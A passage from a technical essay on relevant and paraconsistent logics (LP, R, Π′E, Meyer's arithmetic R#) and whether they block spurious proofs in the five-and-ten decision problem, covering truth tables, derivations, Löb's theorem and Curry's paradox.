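In the row where A is b and B is f, both A and ¬A are designated and B is not, so explosion is invalid. A ∨ B is also designated, so disjunctive syllogism, from A ∨ B and ¬A to B, is invalid too. Even modus ponens fails for this conditional, because A and A ⊃ B are both designated and B is not. A ⊃ B just means ¬A ∨ B, so modus ponens for it is disjunctive syllogism with the negation in a different place.

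The vacuous conditional, in contrast, is valid: A ⊃ B follows from ¬A, because it is designated in all six rows where ¬A is designated (the last six in the table). LP also has the same tautologies as classical logic, including (A ∧ ¬A) ⊃ B, which looks like a statement of explosion. But LP lacks modus ponens, so that tautology can't be used to derive B from A ∧ ¬A. The deduction theorem still holds in LP, but its converse fails, so a conditional can be valid even when its consequent doesn't follow from its antecedent.

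This is close to the worst combination for an agent. The agent could still derive a vacuous conditional about the action it does not take, but it could not infer B from A ⊃ B and A.

### The relevant logic R

Relevant logicians object to explosion for a different reason, which is less the contradiction than the lack of any connection between A ∧ ¬A and an arbitrary B. The same objection applies to the vacuous conditional, so they want a new conditional that is not defined using "not" and "or".

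In 1956 the German logician Wilhelm Ackermann proposed a "rigorous implication" in which the content of the conclusion is somehow part of the content of the premise. Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap developed the idea into a research programme in Pittsburgh. R is one of their two main systems. Øgaard (2019), in *Non-Boolean Classical Relevant Logics I*, gives axioms for it that come to the following:

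1. A → A
2. A → (A ∨ B), and B → (A ∨ B)
3. (A ∧ B) → A, and (A ∧ B) → B
4. (A ∧ (B ∨ C)) → ((A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C))
5. ((A → B) ∧ (A → C)) → (A → (B ∧ C))
6. ((A → C) ∧ (B → C)) → ((A ∨ B) → C)
7. (A → (A → B)) → (A → B)
8. (A → B) → ((C → A) → (C → B))
9. (A → B) → ((B → C) → (A → C))
10. ¬¬A → A
11. (A → ¬B) → (B → ¬A)
12. (A → ¬A) → ¬A
13. A → ((A → B) → B)

R has two rules, modus ponens for the arrow and adjunction. Axiom 7, contraction, lets a reasoner use a premise twice. As an example of a proof in R, we can derive A → ¬¬A. Substituting ¬A for A and A for B in axiom 11 gives (¬A → ¬A) → (A → ¬¬A). The "if" part is an instance of axiom 1, so A → ¬¬A follows by modus ponens.

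All of these axioms are also true of the material conditional, so R proves nothing that classical logic would reject. It differs in what it cannot prove, and Anderson and Belnap's other way of presenting it, as a system for keeping track of assumptions, makes the reason clearer. Each line of a proof carries the numbers of the assumptions it depends on. To conclude "if B, then ..." from an assumption B, one must have used that assumption. Here is an attempt to prove A → (B → A), which is a theorem of classical logic:

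1. A, depending on {1}. (Assumption.)
2. B, depending on {2}. (Assumption.)
3. A, depending on {1}. (Repeated from 1.)
4. B → A. (Not allowed, because line 3 does not depend on assumption 2.)

Anderson and Belnap allow "and" to join only lines that depend on the same assumptions. Otherwise, one could get round the earlier restriction by joining lines 1 and 2 into A ∧ B, which would depend on {1, 2}, and then taking A out again with both numbers attached.

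As a result, R has *variable sharing*, which means that if A → B is a theorem, then A and B share at least one propositional variable (a letter that stands for a basic statement). Belnap's original proof uses a table of eight values, but Øgaard reports a table of six that also proves the result. The rows give the value of A and the columns the value of B in A → B. The last column gives ¬A.

| A → B | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | ¬A |
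|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **2** | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **1** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| **0** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The values are ordered from 0 up to 5, except that neither 2 nor 3 is above the other. A ∧ B takes the highest value at or below those of both A and B, and A ∨ B takes the lowest value at or above both, so 2 ∧ 3 is 1 and 2 ∨ 3 is 4. Every value except 0 is designated. The axioms of R always have designated values, and the rules never lead from designated values to 0, so a formula that can take the value 0 is not a theorem.

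Suppose A and B have no variable in common. Give every variable in A the value 2 and every variable in B the value 3. Since ¬2, 2 ∧ 2, 2 ∨ 2 and 2 → 2 are all 2, A has the value 2. In the same way, B has the value 3. But 2 → 3 is 0, so A → B is not a theorem.

With A as 2 and B as 3, each of these classical theorems also comes out as 0, so R lacks them all:

- A → (B → A): a true statement follows from anything.
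- ¬A → (A → B): a false statement implies anything.
- (A → B) ∨ (B → A): of any two statements, one implies the other.
- (A ∧ ¬A) → B: a contradiction implies anything.
- A → (B ∨ ¬B): anything implies a tautology.
- (A ∧ (¬A ∨ B)) → B: disjunctive syllogism, written as a conditional.

Only some of these fail to share variables, so variable sharing is necessary but not sufficient for relevance, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relevance Logic* stresses.

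The table also determines which inferences R allows. If A is 2 and B is 0, then A, ¬A and A ∨ B are designated but B is not, so explosion and disjunctive syllogism both fail. The vacuous conditional also fails, because A → B is 0 although ¬A is designated.

R keeps the material conditional. By axiom 2, ¬A still implies ¬A ∨ B, and R proves every classical tautology that uses only "and", "or" and "not". But in R, ¬A ∨ B does not imply A → B. For example, when A is 2 and B is 3, ¬A ∨ B has the value 4 but A → B has the value 0.

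### Impossible worlds and the three-place relation

The six-value table can show that a formula is unprovable in R, but it doesn't explain what the arrow means. The best-known explanation uses worlds.

In the usual semantics for necessity, due to Saul Kripke, each world has a set of worlds accessible from it, and a statement is necessary at a world if it is true at all of these. In these terms, A *strictly implies* B, in C. I. Lewis's sense, at a world if B is true at every accessible world where A is true. Strict implication avoids some of the oddities of the material conditional, but not all. If A ∧ ¬A is true at no world, it still strictly implies everything. And because B strictly implies B at every world, any statement strictly implies that B strictly implies B.

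One way to block such results is to add *impossible worlds*, where the laws of logic fail. Armstrong (2012), in *Who's afraid of impossible worlds?*, describes them as possibly incoherent assignments of truth values to statements. For example, it might be true in one of them that Socrates is a man, that all men are mortal, and that Socrates is immortal.

Richard Routley and Robert Meyer combined such worlds with a relation R among three worlds, which happens to have the same letter as the logic. Their condition for the arrow is:

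A → B is true at world a if, whenever Rabc holds and A is true at b, B is true at c.

If b and c were always the same world, this would be Kripke's condition for strict implication again. Because they can differ, even B → B can fail. It fails at a if Rabc holds for some b where B is true and some c where B is not. Suppose A is also true at a. In a simplified version of the semantics, certain worlds count as *normal*, and A → C is true at a normal world only if C is true at every world where A is. So A → (B → B) is false at the normal worlds, and it is not a logical truth, because the logical truths are the statements true at all normal worlds.

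Conditions on the three-place relation correspond to axioms. For example, if Raaa holds for every world a, then ((A → B) ∧ A) → B is valid. If Rabc always implies Rbac, then axiom 13 is valid.

To handle negation, Richard Routley and Val Routley paired each world a with a world a*, and made ¬A true at a if A is false at a*. If A is true at a and false at a*, then A and ¬A are both true at a, but an unrelated B need not be. J. Michael Dunn interprets a* as the most informative world compatible with a.

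Several logicians have interpreted Rabc in terms of information. Dunn takes it to mean that the information in a and b combined is contained in c. Jon Barwise suggested, and Greg Restall developed, a reading that treats b and c as sites where someone can receive information, and a as a channel between them. When a television in a living room shows the news, the living room and the studio are sites, and the wires and satellites between them are the channel. A → B is true of a channel if, whenever A holds at a site at one end, B holds at the site at the other.

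On this account, a conditional expresses a connection that carries information. That is much closer than "not A, or B" to what an agent wants to know about its actions, but the conditional is still not a counterfactual. Routley and Plumwood, and separately Mares and Fuhrmann, have given theories of counterfactuals based on relevant logic, both of which add a further relation between worlds.

### Relevance without paraconsistency

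R is both relevant and paraconsistent, but a logic can have either property without the other. LP is paraconsistent but not relevant, since it allows the vacuous conditional. Øgaard constructed a relevant logic, Π′E, that is explosive, although most logicians had supposed that relevant logics were always paraconsistent.

Anderson and Belnap had two tests for relevance. One was variable sharing. The other was their Entailment Theorem, which links theorems with an arrow to derivations in which the premises are really used, and they thought that passing it was both necessary and sufficient. Π′E passes both tests. Its crucial axiom is

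((A ∧ (¬A ∨ B)) ∧ (B → B)) → B

This is disjunctive syllogism with B → B added to the "if" part. The addition looks idle, since B → B is an axiom anyway, but it is enough for explosion:

1. A. (Premise.)
2. ¬A. (Premise.)
3. ¬A ∨ B. (From 2, by disjunction introduction.)
4. B → B. (Axiom.)
5. (A ∧ (¬A ∨ B)) ∧ (B → B). (From 1, 3 and 4, by adjunction.)
6. B. (From 5 and the crucial axiom, by modus ponens.)

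Yet (A ∧ ¬A) → B is not a theorem, so variable sharing still holds. The simple deduction theorem would turn the derivation into that conditional, but no relevant logic can have it. Since B → B is an axiom, it is derivable from any premise A, and the deduction theorem would then give A → (B → B), which violates variable sharing when A and B have no variable in common.

A defender of the old view could reply that the derivation uses B → B as an unstated premise. Øgaard grants something like this. If "B follows from the premises" means that the conjunction of the premises implies B by the arrow, with no help from the axioms, then Π′E is paraconsistent. It explodes only in the ordinary sense, in which a proof may use axioms freely. Øgaard also calls the logic somewhat ad hoc, but a sequel extends R itself to an explosive logic that keeps variable sharing. Øgaard also shows that classical logic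 satisfies the Entailment Theorem, so satisfying it is not enough to make a logic relevant.

The vacuous conditional is a different matter, because no logic with variable sharing that proves ¬¬(C → C) can have it. Let A be ¬(C → C). Then ¬A is a theorem, and the vacuous conditional would make ¬(C → C) → B a theorem as well, even where B and C have no variable in common. All four combinations of the two principles therefore occur:

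| Logic | Conditional | Explosion: A, ¬A ⊢ B | Vacuous conditional from ¬A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | ⊃ | Yes | Yes |
| LP | ⊃ | No | Yes |
| Π′E | → | Yes | No |
| R | → | No | No |

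## The five-and-ten argument replayed in a relevant logic

Spurious proofs use the vacuous conditional to derive absurd claims about the action not taken. The relevant logic R lacks this conditional, which is why Armstrong proposed using a relevant logic.

Armstrong used Slepnev's world, in which U() returns 5 if A() = 1 and 10 otherwise. The misleading sentence is L:

L: A() = 1 → U() = 5, and A() ≠ 1 → U() = −200

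Armstrong calls such sentences self-confirming. Like Slepnev's X, L becomes true because the agent acts on it, and L's second half is then only vacuously true. Any number could replace −200, which this U() never returns.

Armstrong argued that with a relevant arrow, the second half of L no longer becomes true when the agent returns 1. This leaves the proof of "if L is provable, then L" incomplete, so Armstrong expected the argument to fail even in a logic that keeps Löb's theorem.

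### The steps in three logics

The table breaks the argument into steps. Classical logic and LP use the material conditional for the arrows in L, and R uses its own conditional.

| Step | Classical logic | LP | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "L has a proof" and the code to A() = 1, by modus ponens | Yes | No | Yes |
| From the code of U() to A() = 1 → U() = 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| From A() = 1 to "it is not the case that A() ≠ 1" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
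| From there to "it is not the case that A() ≠ 1, or U() = −200" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| From there to A() ≠ 1 → U() = −200 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Joining the two conditionals with "and" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

LP fails only in the first row, which doesn't help a designer. A reasoner needs modus ponens to follow a program from one line to the next, so an agent without it loses its good predictions along with the bad ones. If the agent learns A() = 1 another way, such as by direct calculation, the vacuous conditional follows at once. LP does block the inference from A() ≠ 1 → U() = −200 and A() ≠ 1 to U() = −200, but the agent never makes this inference. It only compares the number in the conditional with another number, so LP alone leaves the agent as exposed to spurious proofs as before.

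The argument fails in R at the fifth row, as Armstrong wanted. R still proves the disjunction in the fourth row, so the designer must also make the agent look for theorems with the relevant arrow and ignore those of the form "not A, or B".

A repair should also leave the honest conditionals in place. In a purely propositional version of the five-and-ten problem, R does this. Let a₅ and a₁₀ stand for the two actions and u₀, u₅ and u₁₀ for the three utilities, with no further structure. Give the agent these premises:

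- a₅, u₅ and ¬a₁₀ (it takes the $5, gets 5, and does not take the $10)
- a₅ → u₅ and a₁₀ → u₁₀ (the code of the world)
- a₅ → ¬a₁₀, u₅ → ¬u₁₀ and u₅ → ¬u₀ (actions and utilities exclude each other)

The six-value table for R shows that the spurious conditional a₁₀ → u₀ does not follow from the premises. If a₅ and u₅ have the value 1, a₁₀ and u₁₀ the value 4, and u₀ the value 0, then every premise has a value other than 0, but a₁₀ → u₀ has the value 0. The conditional a₁₀ → u₅, the claim that taking the $10 would make no difference, also has the value 0. The correct conditional a₁₀ → u₁₀ remains available because it is a premise, so Armstrong's proposal fully succeeds at this level.

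### Arithmetic with a relevant arrow

An agent that reasons about programs needs more than propositional letters, because statements such as "A() = 10" and "U() = 0" are about numbers, which have their own laws. Testing the proposal properly therefore requires a theory of arithmetic based on R.

Robert Meyer, whose semantics for R uses the three-place relation between worlds, worked out such a theory in the 1970s and called it R#. His short announcement of 1976 is now available as Meyer (2021), in *Relevant Arithmetic*, and the full account remained unpublished until Meyer (2021), in *Arithmetic Formulated Relevantly*. R# has the axioms and rules of R, standard principles for "all" and "some", and the following axioms for numbers, in which x′ is the successor of x, the next number after it:

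- N1. x′ = y′ → x = y
- N2. x′ ≠ 0
- N3. x = y → x′ = y′
- N4. x = y → (x = z → y = z)
- N5. x + 0 = x
- N6. x + y′ = (x + y)′
- N7. x × 0 = 0
- N8. x × y′ = (x × y) + x

A rule of induction also lets us infer F(x) from F(0) and F(x) → F(x′). These are the usual axioms of Peano arithmetic, with relevant implication in place of material implication. The numeral 5 is short for 0′′′′′.

Meyer's reasons for wanting the theory sound close to what an agent needs. On his view, the material conditional only combines facts into more complicated facts, whereas the relevant arrow is meant to record a connection between them. His example is 0 = 2, which is false and so materially implies everything, including 0 = 1. But someone who imagines that 0 equals 2 has no reason to think that it also equals 1. In arithmetic modulo 2, where only the remainder after division by 2 counts, 0 equals 2 but not 1. Meyer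 wanted logic to let people ask what would follow if 0 were 2, even though it isn't.

### A relevant proof of the spurious conditional

Meyer's papers do not discuss agents, and Armstrong's post does not discuss R#, but the five-and-ten problem is easy to put to Meyer's axioms. Suppose the theory proves A() = 5 and U() = 5, as it should if the agent takes the $5. Then:

1. A() = 10 → 5 = 10. (N4 gives A() = 5 → (A() = 10 → 5 = 10), and A() = 5 is a theorem.)
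2. 5 = 10 → 0 = 5. (N1, used five times: 5 = 10 → 4 = 9, 4 = 9 → 3 = 8, and so on.)
3. 0 = 5 → U() = 0. (N4 again, since U() = 5 is a theorem.)
4. A() = 10 → U() = 0. (From 1, 2 and 3, because R allows arrows to be chained.)

Step 3 also needs the symmetry of identity, to turn 0 = 5 into 5 = 0 and U() = 5 into 5 = U(). Symmetry also follows from N4. Substituting x for z in N4 gives x = y → (x = x → y = x). R allows swapping the two antecedents, which gives x = x → (x = y → y = x). Since x = x is a theorem, x = y → y = x follows.

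Line 4 is the same spurious conditional that classical logic gave, and an agent that compares it with A() = 5 → U() = 5 takes the $5. Yet nothing in the proof is vacuous. No step relies on A() = 10 being false, and each "if" part does real work in reaching the "then" part. Nor would it help to treat A() = 5 and U() = 5 as assumptions whose use the logic must track, because the proof uses both. R# proves the whole chain as a single theorem:

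A() = 5 → (U() = 5 → (A() = 10 → U() = 0))

Variable sharing, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a formal way of keeping theorems on topic, does not protect against the spurious proof in the arithmetic version. In the propositional version, a₁₀ and u₀ were separate topics, and no law led from one to the other. But A() = 10 and U() = 0 are both equations between numbers, so they share a topic, and the laws of identity and successor connect them.

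The proof also shows that the relevant arrow holds A() = 5 fixed. Having proved this equation, the theory still uses it under the supposition that A() = 10, and so derives 5 = 10. The agent instead needs to keep arithmetic as it is and suppose that its own program has a different output.

### Which utilities the agent can prove

R# still proves far fewer conditionals than classical logic. Slaney (2024) reports in *A Fresh Look at Relevant Number Theory* that, for numerals, a = b implies c = d in R# if and only if the difference between a and b divides the difference between c and d. A() and U() are both provably 5, so A() = 10 → U() = u is provable exactly when 5 = 10 → 5 = u is, which requires 5 to divide the difference between 5 and u. This holds when u is any multiple of 5, such as 0 or 10, but not when u is 7.

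Slaney describes a small model in which we can check the case of 7. It has the numbers 0 to 4, with addition and multiplication modulo 5, so the successor of 4 is 0. Its truth values are T (plain truth), F (plain falsehood) and t, a weak kind of truth whose negation is also t. An equation has the value t if its two sides are equal modulo 5, and F otherwise. Every theorem of R# has the value T or t in this model. This includes N2, even though 4′ = 0 holds here, because the negation of 4′ = 0 also has the value t. The equation 5 = 10 has the value t and 5 = 7 has the value F. An arrow from t to F has the value F, so 5 = 10 → 5 = 7 is not a theorem.

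The theory proves the correct conditional, A() = 10 → U() = 10, because U() returns whatever A() returns in the five-and-ten world. But it also proves A() = 10 → U() = 0, and the same conditional with 5 or 15 in place of 0, and nothing in the form of these theorems distinguishes the correct one. The same problem arises in classical logic, where such conditionals are provable for all numbers rather than only for multiples of 5.

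The multiples of 5 arise because the actions of taking the $5 and $10 bills are labelled 5 and 10, which differ by 5. The table below shows the results of Slaney's test when a programmer uses other labels but the action the agent takes is still worth 5 and the other is still worth 10. The last column is for arithmetic based on R without contraction, the rule that lets a premise be used twice. In that arithmetic, a = b implies c = d only if the difference between a and b equals the difference between c and d.

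| Label of the action taken | Label of the other action | Utilities R# can prove for the other action | Without contraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0, 5, 10, 15 and so on | 0 and 10 |
| 1 | 2 | Every number | 4 and 6 |
| 1 | 1001 | 5, 1005, 2005 and so on | 1005 |

The true answer is 10 in every row. With the most natural labels, 1 and 2, R# is no better than classical logic, because 1 = 2 gives 0 = 1, which implies every equation. With labels that are far apart, R# no longer derives the low spurious utilities, but it no longer derives the correct one either. A prediction of an action's outcome should not depend on the arbitrary number used to label the action.

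The last column also shows that the original failure does not depend on contraction, which the four-line proof never uses. Contraction adds the further multiples. Adding 5 to both sides of 0 = 5 gives 5 = 10, but combining this with 0 = 5 to reach 0 = 10 uses the supposition twice. Contraction also accounts for the 5 in the first row, the claim that the agent gets the same amount either way. By N4, x = y → (x = y → y = y), and contraction shortens this to x = y → y = y. The false equation 5 = 10 thus implies the true equation 10 = 10, from which 5 = 5 and then U() = 5 follow. Dropping contraction stops this. *Linear Arithmetic Desecsed* (Slaney, Meyer and Restall 1998) reports that in the resulting arithmetic no false equation implies a true one. For an agent, this removes the $5 estimate but leaves the more dangerous $0 estimate.

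### Adding the honest conditional by hand

A designer might respond to the third row by adding the missing conditional as an axiom. After all, it is just a line of the world's code. But the honest conditional is itself enough to produce a spurious one. Suppose the theory proves U() = 5, and the designer adds A() = 1001 → U() = 10:

1. A() = 1001 → U() = 10. (The added axiom.)
2. U() = 10 → 5 = 10. (N4, since U() = 5 is a theorem.)
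3. 5 = 10 → 0 = 5. (N1, five times.)
4. 0 = 5 → U() = 0. (N4, since U() = 5 is a theorem.)
5. A() = 1001 → U() = 0. (From 1 to 4, by chaining.)

This proof uses nothing about A(). Any other statement could replace "A() = 1001", including an atomic proposition such as a₁₀. Representing the actions as atomic propositions therefore does not protect the agent as long as the utilities are numbers. The agent avoided the spurious proof in the propositional version because the utilities were atomic propositions too.

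The false utility is as far below what the agent gets as the true utility is above it. The other action pays $5 more than the agent gets, but the theory proves that it pays $5 less. If the better bill were worth $20, the false utility would be −10, which does not exist in a theory of natural numbers. It would exist in a theory with negative numbers that allows subtraction from both sides of an equation, and utilities are often negative.

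Armstrong's sentence L has "A() ≠ 1" where these examples have "A() = 10" or "A() = 1001", and the proposal does work in R# for L as written. Meyer and Restall (1999) prove in *"Strenge" Arithmetics* that no negated equation implies an equation in R#. Their proof uses four values, F, t, f and T, of which only F counts as untrue. It assigns t to every equation, whether or not the equation is correct. Every negated equation then has the value f, and an implication from f to t has the value F. Since no theorem of R# has the value F, A() ≠ 1 → U() = u is unprovable for every u.

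That rules out spurious second halves for L, but it also rules out the correct one, A() ≠ 1 → U() = 10. An agent that describes its alternative as "not action 1" can't prove anything about the alternative's utility. If the designer adds the correct conditional as an axiom, the five-line proof applies again and gives A() ≠ 1 → U() = 0. With negative numbers and contraction, one can also derive Armstrong's −200, because 5 and −200 differ by 205, which is a multiple of 5.

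### What the derivation assumes

The argument above treats A() and U() as terms, or expressions that stand for numbers, and assumes that the theory can prove their values. Strictly speaking, the language of R# has no such terms for programs, because it builds terms only from 0, successor, addition and multiplication. A logician would normally express "A returns 10" with a long formula meaning that some number codes a complete run of A ending in 10.

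If a formula replaces the term, step 1 needs a separate proof that "A returns 10" relevantly implies 5 = 10, given that A returns 5. Classical arithmetic easily proves that a program has only one output. Whether R# proves this with the relevant arrow depends on how the formula describes a run, so a designer could try to stop the derivation here. But the designer would also have to show that the agent can still reason from "A returns 10" through the code of U() to a utility. If it can, the same question arises for U(), because the spurious conditional becomes derivable again once "U returns 10" relevantly implies 5 = 10.

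R# also gives the agent no way to refute the bad conditionals. Every theorem of R# is true when its arrows are read as material conditionals, and a material conditional with a false "if" part is true, so R# can never prove the negation of one of these conditionals. Meyer and Restall note that neither 0 = 2 → 0 = 1 nor its negation is provable, even in a version of R# with a much stronger form of induction.

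They were unhappy with this and built another arithmetic on E, the second of Anderson and Belnap's two main systems. In this arithmetic, a conditional counts as false whenever a certain base theory fails to prove it. The agent could then reject the claim that the $10 yields 7, but not the claim that it yields 0, because the base theory has the same axioms for identity and successor, and the four-line proof also works there.

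### How Armstrong's proposal was received

The commenter endoself complained that nothing explained why one paraconsistent logic rather than another should be right for this problem, and added that probability theory, not a nonclassical logic, had solved the problem of ordinary uncertainty. Armstrong answered that the post presented these logics informally to see whether they could be useful for UDT, and did not advocate them.

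Armstrong's follow-up post, *If you can't be right, at least be relevant*, uses "dialectical logic", a system with thirteen axiom schemas, as one example of a relevant logic, but gives no reason to prefer it to R for agents. This omission is more serious in arithmetic, because what the agent can prove about the $10 bill depends on whether the logic has contraction, and neither version singles out the true answer.

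In the comments on *Who's afraid of impossible worlds?*, Yudkowsky asked what real task an AI could not solve if its builder left out the post's ideas. Armstrong replied that a paraconsistent logic is weaker than a classical one, so an AI using it could solve less. The hope was that it would still solve a lot and would lose the spurious proofs. In R#, however, the agent loses the proof that the $10 yields 7 and keeps the spurious proof that it yields 0.

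Armstrong expected that replacing A → B with the conditional probability P(B | A) would work best, but he still thought the logicians' work was worth a glance in case it gave someone an idea. A commenter called twanvl pointed out that conditional probability can involve dividing by zero, a problem Demski and Garrabrant later stressed.

Vladimir Nesov objected more fundamentally that the problems with UDT were puzzles to understand, not obstacles to get around. He said that a workaround does not obviously explain what was wrong or why the workaround should succeed. Armstrong replied that the problem was already known to be another paradox of self-reference, like the liar, so it made sense to look at systems designed to avoid such paradoxes. Nesov distinguished techniques that avoid a problem from techniques that clarify it, and gave Gödel's coding of sentences as numbers as an example of one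 that clarifies, because it turned a confusing paradox into a complicated but intelligible structure.

The derivation in R# supports Nesov's view. The four lines from A() = 5 to A() = 10 → U() = 0 contain no self-reference, no contradiction among the premises and no vacuous conditional. Self-reference may explain how the theory proves A() = 5 before the agent has acted, but not why it then derives the wrong utility for taking the $10. The error arises because the theory still uses A() = 5 when deriving what follows from A() = 10, which a relevant logic allows.

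## Whether Löb's theorem survives in a weaker logic

An agent that reasons in R# and knows it will take the $5 can derive a wrong utility for taking the $10. But for this to affect its choice, the agent has to prove A() = 5 before it acts, and in Slepnev's example that proof uses Löb's theorem. A logic without Löb's theorem might therefore protect the agent, even if its conditional remained unreliable for reasoning about the action not taken.

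### The proof, rule by rule

Löb's theorem depends partly on how □ behaves. Saitou and Noguchi, who had a computer check proofs of Gödel's theorems in the language Lean 4, list the usual requirements in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026):

- D1: if the theory proves A, it also proves □A.
- D2: the theory proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: the theory proves □A → □□A.

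They treat the existence of *fixed points*, sentences provably equivalent to a claim about themselves, as a separate requirement. For Löb's theorem, the fixed point is ψ, which amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then P":

ψ ↔ (□ψ → P)

Now suppose the theory proves □P → P. The proof of P goes as follows:

1. ψ → (□ψ → P). (Fixed point, left to right.)
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → P)). (From 1, by D1.)
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → P). (From 2, by D2 and modus ponens.)
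4. □(□ψ → P) → (□□ψ → □P). (D2.)
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □P). (From 3 and 4, by chaining.)
6. □□ψ → (□ψ → □P). (From 5, by swapping the antecedents.)
7. □ψ → □□ψ. (D3.)
8. □ψ → (□ψ → □P). (From 7 and 6, by chaining.)
9. □ψ → □P. (From 8, by contraction.)
10. □ψ → P. (From 9 and the supposition □P → P, by chaining.)
11. ψ. (From 10 and the fixed point, right to left, by modus ponens.)
12. □ψ. (From 11, by D1.)
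13. P. (From 10 and 12, by modus ponens.)

The use of contraction in line 9 is easy to overlook because many presentations go straight from lines 5 and 7 to line 9. The proof needs □ψ twice, once to show that □ψ → P is provable and once to show that □ψ itself is provable. Contraction merges the two uses into one.

The same double use appears in *Gödel's Incompleteness after Joyal* (2020), where van Dijk and Gietelink Oldenziel prove a version of Löb's theorem in category theory, for structures that in general have no ordinary implication connective. The sixth step of their proof relies on the lemma that φ yields χ whenever φ yields ψ and ψ yields χ given φ. They prove the lemma by pairing φ with the ψ obtained from it, which requires two copies of φ, one to keep and one to derive ψ.

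Nothing in the thirteen lines involves "not", "or" or a contradiction, so the proof uses neither explosion nor disjunctive syllogism. It uses four rules for the conditional:

| Rule | Classical logic, ⊃ | LP, ⊃ | R, → | R without contraction, → |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chaining | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Swapping antecedents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contraction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

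R rejects explosion but has all four rules, so rejecting explosion does not by itself remove Löb's theorem. The proof fails in LP at line 3, where it first uses modus ponens, and in R without contraction at line 9.

### The parallel with Curry's paradox

Contraction has the same role in a paradox about truth named after the logician Haskell Curry. Take the sentence "If this sentence is true, then P", where P can be anything, such as "pigs can fly". Call the sentence C and write T(C) for "C is true", so that C ↔ (T(C) → P). Add the *truth schema*, which says that T(A) ↔ A for every sentence A. Then:

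1. T(C) → (T(C) → P). (From the truth schema and the meaning of C, by chaining.)
2. T(C) → P. (From 1, by contraction.)
3. C. (From 2 and the meaning of C, by modus ponens.)
4. T(C). (From 3, by the truth schema.)
5. P. (From 2 and 4, by modus ponens.)

The derivation therefore proves that pigs can fly. Line 1 has almost the same form as line 8 of Löb's proof, □ψ → (□ψ → □P). But the truth schema takes us from T(A) to A for every A, whereas a consistent theory does not generally prove □A → A. The argument about provability therefore reaches only □P, and needs the assumption □P → P to reach P. The argument about truth is a paradox because it proves every sentence, while Löb's theorem applies only to those P for which the theory already proves □P → P.

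Curry's paradox doesn't use explosion either, so a logician who wants to keep the truth schema and self-reference has to weaken the conditional, for example by giving up contraction or modus ponens. LP gives up modus ponens. If P is false, the Curry sentence C can have the value b (both true and false), so T(C) and T(C) ⊃ P both have designated values but P doesn't.

### What a relevant arithmetic would have to prove

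R has the rules the proof needs, but Löb's theorem is about a theory of arithmetic and its provability predicate. The proof works in R# only if the fixed point and the conditions D1 to D3 hold for relevant implication. Their holding for the material conditional does not guarantee this.

A common way of constructing fixed points can fail in R. It takes ψ to be the statement that some number has a certain property and is the result of a certain substitution into a formula. The proof of equivalence then uses a theorem S about the substitution to infer A → (S ∧ A) for another statement A. R does not generally allow this, because A → (S ∧ A) yields A → S, and in a relevant logic a theorem does not follow from every statement. The problem disappears if the language has a term for the result of the substitution, because one can then replace the term with the numeral it provably equals. The five-and-ten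 argument in R# similarly assumed terms for A() and U().

D2 says that a proof of A → B and a proof of A together give a proof of B. There are two ways to write this:

- (□(A → B) ∧ □A) → □B
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)

The two versions are equivalent in classical logic. In R, the nested version implies the version with "and", but not the other way round. *Exportation*, the rule that would give the reverse implication, would also turn (A ∧ B) → A into A → (B → A), which R rejects. So a relevant arithmetic might prove the version with "and" but not the nested version, which is the form of D2 used above.

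Removing contraction would not be enough to escape Löb's theorem. A designer would also have to make sure that the version of D2 with "and" did not hold. Suppose the theory has that version, along with the rule that if it proves A → B, it proves □A → □B. This rule gives line 3 directly from line 1. Line 3 and D3 then show that □ψ implies both □(□ψ → P) and □□ψ, and this version of D2 gives □P. The proof needs no separate contraction step, because two statements joined by "and" may both come from the same premise.

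The meaning of □ matters even in classical arithmetic. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) gives the example of *Rosser provability*, in which, roughly, a proof of A counts only if there is no smaller proof of ¬A. Peano arithmetic proves that 0 = 1 is not Rosser-provable, so Rosser provability must violate D2 or D3. But this does not make the original agent safe. Slepnev's Q accepts any valid proof of X, so the □ in the argument about Q has to mean ordinary provability.

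### RGL, a relevant logic of provability

One can also study Löb's theorem in a relevant logic by adding it as an axiom. Logicians do this in *provability logic*, which treats □ as an operator on sentences and leaves out the details of coding. The standard classical system is GL, named after Gödel and Löb. Robert Solovay proved that GL captures exactly the general laws of provability in Peano arithmetic, and Saitou and Noguchi checked this result by computer.

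Edwin Mares studied relevant counterparts of GL in *The incompleteness of RGL* (2001). They extend RK, which is R with basic principles for □. RKL adds the Löb axiom, □(□A → A) → □A, to RK, and RGL also adds □A → □□A. GL does not need this second axiom because it follows from the Löb axiom in classical logic, but the usual derivation relies on A → (B → A), which R lacks.

Mares proved that RKL and RGL are both incomplete with respect to the usual worlds semantics for RK, which builds on Routley and Meyer's three-place relation. Any arrangement of worlds that makes all the theorems of RGL true also makes a further schema true, but Mares showed that RGL does not prove every instance of that schema. If it did, it would no longer be a relevant logic.

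This makes RGL harder to work with. If a formula has a counterexample among these models, RGL still doesn't prove it, but RGL may also fail to prove a formula that has none. Mares's result gives no reason to think that relevance and Löb's theorem are incompatible, since RGL has the theorem as an axiom. But it also doesn't establish that provability in R# obeys the axioms of RGL. That would require checking the conditions above, and showing that RGL captures provability in R# exactly would take a relevant counterpart of Solovay's theorem.

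### What R# can say about its own consistency

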